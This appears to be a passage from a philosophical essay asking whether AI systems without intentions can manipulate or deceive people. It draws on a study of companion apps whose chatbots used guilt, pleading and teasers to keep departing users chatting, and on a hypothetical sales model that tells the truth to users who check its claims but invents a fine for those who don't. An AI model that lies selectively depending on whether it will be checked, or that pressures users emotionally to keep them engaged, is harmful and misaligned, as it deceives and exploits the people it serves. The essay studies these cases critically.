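Companion apps offer AI friends or romantic partners, and many make more money when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye, using 200 replies from each. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used tactics such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the chatbot would suffer. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used such tactics.

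De Freitas and colleagues then tested several of these tactics on 1,161 American adults. After chatting with an AI companion for 15 minutes, each participant said goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Because the researchers scripted these replies, the experiment shows how people react to them but can't show what a system would learn to say. The audit doesn't show whether the apps' tactics came from training, from instructions or from imitating human conversation.

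All five replies kept people chatting longer. After a polite farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 more messages. After "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" they sent 0.93. After the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent 3.60.

The pleading reply looks like an attempt to make people feel undeserved guilt, but guilt didn't explain why they stayed. Curiosity explained why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say. That curiosity might be reasonable or not, depending on whether there was anything worth hearing.

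The other explanation was anger, which led people to send more messages, though not to stay longer overall. One scripted reply described the chatbot grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let go, and some participants wrote back to complain. Annoyance at a product designed to keep users from leaving seems fitting, at least if it is directed at the company behind the product. These participants would then resemble the opponents of Klenk's politician, whose justified anger led them to do what he wanted. They weren't badly fooled, since about three-quarters of those who kept chatting repeated that they meant to leave. But a system rewarded for the number of messages users sent would still have learned to provoke them.

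## Can a system without intentions manipulate people into the truth?

Suppose the model trained to sell boiler services can identify which people check its claims. It gives them its true warning about carbon monoxide and gives everyone else its false warning about a fine.

On the objective version, the model manipulates the non-checkers, whether or not it means to, because it gives them a false belief. But on this version it does not manipulate the checkers, because they have a true belief that they have confirmed for themselves. The influencer-relative version depends on what the influencer thinks of the belief, and a language model may not think anything.

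Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, but settling that question wouldn't help much here. If the model has beliefs, it presumably believes the warning about carbon monoxide, so on the influencer-relative version it isn't manipulating the checkers. If training has also led it to believe that the fine is real, it isn't manipulating the non-checkers either. That could happen, since Wei and colleagues found that their models got worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on.

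### Manipulation without a manipulator's mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different versions of a website and keeps whichever ones increase some behaviour, such as buying a product. The algorithm could end up with tactics we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One possible response is that manipulation doesn't require intention or a state of mind.

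Some human cases support the idea that manipulation doesn't require intentions. In an example from the philosopher Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who she thinks neglect her. She seems to be manipulating them into feeling guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend to. But Joan has a mind, and we naturally assume that some resentment explains the presents. Her case suggests that manipulators needn't know what they are doing, which is a much weaker claim than that they needn't have intentions at all.

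If no state of mind is necessary, we have to identify manipulation by its effects or its methods. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey hold a view of this kind about deception, which Sven Nyholm discusses in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's collection. They think a technology deceives people if dealing with it leaves them with false ideas, even if the technology can't intend anything. The boiler model therefore deceives the non-checkers but not the checkers. A similar test for manipulation would imply that the model doesn't manipulate the checkers either, unless there is some fault in how they reached their belief. It is hard to see what that fault could be, since they looked the claim up.

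The opposite response is that manipulation requires intent. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that standard accounts presuppose a manipulative intention or attitude, and that we often can't find one behind the algorithms that select the posts and adverts people see. Graff concludes that "manipulation" is the wrong diagnosis in those cases. On this view, the model manipulates neither group. The company might still manipulate the non-checkers through the model, for example if its managers know about the invented fine and leave the model running. But managers who look only at the number of bookings may not know what is in either message.

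Other positions fall in between. In the same collection, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson suggest that we might talk as if machines could manipulate us, even if they don't literally do so. They also consider revising the concept of manipulation in light of its purpose. If the purpose is to warn people about messages that will mislead them, the concept should cover the invented fine but not the warning about carbon monoxide. It should arguably cover the model's dealings with both groups if the purpose is to identify influencers whom people shouldn't rely on, because the checkers are safe from the model only as long as they keep checking.

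Nyholm suggests that machines can relate to people in a "manipulation-like" way, doing some of what manipulators do without being moral agents. He compares this to a robot imitating a sad facial expression without feeling sad. Following Marcia Baron, he counts deceiving people, pressuring them and playing on their emotions as forms of manipulation. The invented fine resembles the first two. The warning about carbon monoxide may frighten the checkers, but their fear is fitting, and a safety inspector would tell them the same thing. If the warning is manipulation-like, it must be because of how the model came to send it.

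Nyholm also proposes that people and machines can manipulate together. A military robot may operate by itself for a while, but people designed it, monitor it and decide whether to keep using it. The boiler company wants bookings, and the model produces the wording that gets them. Together they are much like the saleswoman who showed the pharmacist all six studies because they happened to be favourable. Anyone who thinks she manipulated him can say the same about the company and the checkers. But the comparison is weaker if the company's staff would have been horrified to learn about the fine, because she would knowingly have hidden unfavourable studies, whereas none of them would knowingly have lied.

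### What training selects for

On the indifference view, manipulators don't choose their means in order to reveal reasons. This seems to require someone who chooses, but Klenk avoids the problem by interpreting purposeful influence in terms of function, which he says a design can have even if nobody intended the outcome. For example, some websites make it hard to cancel a subscription, and the function of this design is to lock customers in. Similarly, a system that recommends videos may have the function of keeping people watching.

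On one common view, the function of hearts is to pump blood, not to make noise, because natural selection favoured hearts that pumped blood. Likewise, the boiler model sends its two messages because similar messages led to bookings during training. Both messages therefore have the function of getting people to book, which satisfies Klenk's first condition.

His second condition, indifference to revealing reasons, is easy to apply to the non-checkers, since the fine doesn't exist and so can't be a reason for anything. It is harder to apply to the checkers, because the carbon monoxide warning worked on them by giving them a reason that held up when they looked into it. Revealing a real reason may therefore be part of the message's function, just as contracting is part of the heart's function because that is how the heart pumps. If so, the model isn't manipulating the checkers.

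The same problem arose for the politician whose voters were too clever to accept bad arguments. If Klenk again replies that revealing reasons must be the final aim, then almost any model a company trains to sell things will manipulate every customer, however good its arguments are.

We could also judge the model by how it treats both groups together. This can greatly change its score on the index of indifference to truth from *Machine Bullshit*. Suppose the model internally rates the warning as true and the fine as false. It then scores 0 with the checkers, like an honest speaker, and 0 with the non-checkers, like a consistent liar. But if the groups are the same size and we combine them, its claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs, and it scores 1.

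This is a reason to call the model as a whole indifferent to the truth, but it doesn't follow that the model manipulates the checkers. If a newspaper printed careful reports for its subscribers and invented gossip for everyone else, the subscribers might reasonably cancel, but the paper wouldn't have misled them.

### Can something that can't care be indifferent?

We usually call people indifferent when they could have cared. It would be odd to say that a stone is indifferent to the people who trip over it. Klenk admits to a similar doubt in a note to his 2022 chapter. He had argued earlier that technology's inability to care about our reasons supports calling it manipulative, but he is no longer sure whether this inability makes technology manipulative or means that the word doesn't apply to it.

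The functional interpretation helps to some extent. Designers make a smoke alarm sound when there is smoke because people then have a reason to leave, so the alarm has the function of revealing reasons even though it can't care about anyone. If a landlord installed an identical-looking alarm that went off whenever he wanted the building empty, it would lack that function, and we could call it indifferent in this limited sense without supposing that it has any attitudes.

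However, this sense is very broad. An alarm clock gets people out of bed without revealing any reason to get up, and nobody thinks it manipulates them. That may be because its owner set it, but this explanation relies on the owner's consent, which Klenk's two conditions don't mention. The functional sense also leaves out some of what seems wrong with human manipulators. The saleswoman sees the pharmacist merely as someone to sell to, whereas perhaps nobody has any attitude towards a particular checker.

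The last option in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's list is that an algorithm might be manipulative because its designer didn't take enough care to make it avoid manipulative methods. This doesn't identify which methods are manipulative, but the boiler company was clearly careless, since it rewarded bookings and never asked how the model was getting them.

If the company had penalised false claims during training, the non-checkers would probably have heard about carbon monoxide instead of a fine, but the checkers would have received the same message. The company carelessly exposed the checkers to a risk, like a driver who runs a red light without hitting anyone. We can criticise it for that without saying it manipulated them.

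### Starting with the person influenced

Klenk's separate account of being manipulated requires an injustice that explains the target's belief or action, but it doesn't require a manipulator. Othello's complaint about his own beliefs would be the same if Iago turned out to be an android. The injustice doesn't need a present-day culprit either. Klenk borrows an example from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, in which women in the 1970s couldn't properly communicate their experiences of sexual harassment because society lacked the concepts for them.

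Klenk's examples of technology that contributes to injustice include underpasses so low that some people cannot reach a public beach. He accepts that, on his account, the underpasses manipulate these people. Many readers will think the underpasses keep people out rather than manipulate them, which suggests that the account is too broad.

The account gives a plausible verdict on the non-checkers. If people are entitled to the truth, the model's false message violates that entitlement and explains why they believe in the fine. The checkers received the truth, so a critic would have to find some other injustice. Perhaps people are entitled not to deal with a system that would have sent them a false message if that had worked better.

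Even if they are, that injustice also has to explain the checkers' belief in the relevant way. Klenk illustrates this with an example from David Enoch, in which a hostage comes to love playing the piano because there is almost nothing else in the cellar. Her captivity is unjust and helped to cause this love, but she could have developed it in similar circumstances without any injustice, so her love isn't manipulated. Similarly, the checkers would have believed the same warning from an honest company and confirmed it in the same way.

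Suppose instead that, by luck, the town council introduces a fine for neglected boilers on the same day the model invents one, so the non-checkers' belief is true. We could say that Ana, when she lied to Ben, owed him at least what she believed to be true, but the model may not believe anything. The non-checkers can still complain that the company sent them a claim without trying to get it right. If this carelessness wronged them, it explains their belief, because a careful company that hadn't yet heard from the council would not have mentioned a fine. So on Klenk's account, a system without intentions can arguably manipulate people into a true belief, but only if they had a right to more care.

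Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, also starts with the target but doesn't appeal to injustice. Tarsney compares people's beliefs and choices with those they would endorse in "semi-ideal conditions", after seeing all the relevant information available to humanity and having enough time to think. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move people's beliefs further from what they would endorse in those conditions, and manipulative if it tends to do the same to their choices.

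The test applies whether or not the resulting belief is true, so it can count some benevolent influence as deceptive. Tarsney worries that a system designed to produce justified beliefs might hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that people would believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. Hiding the evidence is deceptive on Tarsney's test if those people would still have doubts after seeing everything. But the test can also count honest influence as deceptive. A system that openly gives the same people good evidence that vaccines are safe may also move them away from the doubts they would have after reading everything.

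Suppose an AI system shows the pharmacist only the six favourable studies out of ten. His confidence that the medicine works rises from 50% to about 98%, while all ten studies would have raised it to 80%. His distance from that figure falls from 30 points to about 18, so by this simple measure the selection isn't deceptive. Tarsney also mentions Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure whose result depends on which distribution comes first. The divergence from the 80% distribution to the pharmacist's rises from 0.19 to 0.35, while the divergence in the other direction falls from 0.22 to 0.16.

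The selection is more clearly manipulative in its effect on his choice, even though his belief that the medicine works is true. The six studies take him past the 95% confidence he requires before recommending a medicine, but after reading all ten he would think he shouldn't have recommended this one.

The boiler model's false message, by contrast, is deceptive about the fine but isn't manipulative about the booking if the non-checkers would endorse having a service once they knew about carbon monoxide. The true message to the checkers is neither deceptive nor manipulative, whatever messages the model sends to other people.

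An advantage of Tarsney's test is that researchers could approximate it by measuring what people believe before and after reading a system's messages, and again after careful research. But Tarsney estimates this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model, and proposes training other AI systems to assess messages and supply the missing context.

### What two written rules cover

*Article 5*, paragraph 1(a), of the European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when they do so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The distortion has to come from appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.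 It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. *Recital 29*, an explanatory passage that the European Commission publishes with the Act, mentions harm to people's health and financial interests.

The words "or the effect" mean that the Article can apply even if nobody aims to distort behaviour. But the Article also describes the techniques as "purposefully" manipulative. That is harder to apply to a system without purposes, though a function of the kind Klenk describes might be enough. The main standard is a process norm about informed decisions. The Act adds a condition about harm, as Barnhill's definition adds one about self-interest.

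None of these conditions requires a false belief. Suppose a betting company's system detects when a gambler is exhausted and sends him accurate messages about the size of the jackpot. If this impairs his judgement and he loses his savings, the Article might well apply, even though his beliefs about the jackpot are true. But the Article doesn't cover the warning to the checkers, which neither impairs their decision nor harms them. It probably doesn't cover the invented fine either, because paying for an unplanned boiler service is hardly a significant harm.

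According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August, but no authority had announced any enforcement by February 2026.

The second rule comes from *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI developer Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. It defines deception as an attempt to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. It defines manipulation, by contrast, as an attempt to influence people's beliefs or actions through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency".

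The definition of deception uses a correctness norm, while the definition of manipulation uses a process norm. Anthropic says that Claude should never exploit psychological weaknesses or biases to convince people of something, and it makes no exception for true claims. Kelly's appeal to Bart's fondness for donkeys would presumably break this rule, although it leads Bart to the right candidate. So would the doctor's use of wording to influence her depressed patient. Claude may appeal to emotions if the appeal is "accurate and relevant", which is close to Noggle's requirements that emotions fit and that people attend to what matters for their decision. A deserved guilt trip would therefore be acceptable if the guilt is about the choice at hand, but not if someone uses guilt about a graduation to ask for a car.

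The rule describes manipulation as an attempt, so it treats Claude as having something like aims. But it mostly specifies which means of persuasion Claude may use, and we can often judge those from Claude's messages. Sharing evidence and giving well-reasoned arguments are legitimate, so the rule seems to permit a good argument even if Claude gives it only because it will persuade. A separate rule against hidden agendas might still apply. These rules cover only Claude's own sincere assertions. If the boiler company asks Claude to write an advert, Anthropic's principles about avoiding harm determine whether Claude may help.

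If Claude were messaging the company's customers itself, it could warn them about carbon monoxide but couldn't invent a fine. Judged one at a time, the boiler model's messages to the checkers don't break the rule. But Anthropic wants Claude to rely "only" on legitimate means, and a model that invents a fine whenever its audience won't check doesn't meet that standard, even when it tells the checkers the truth.
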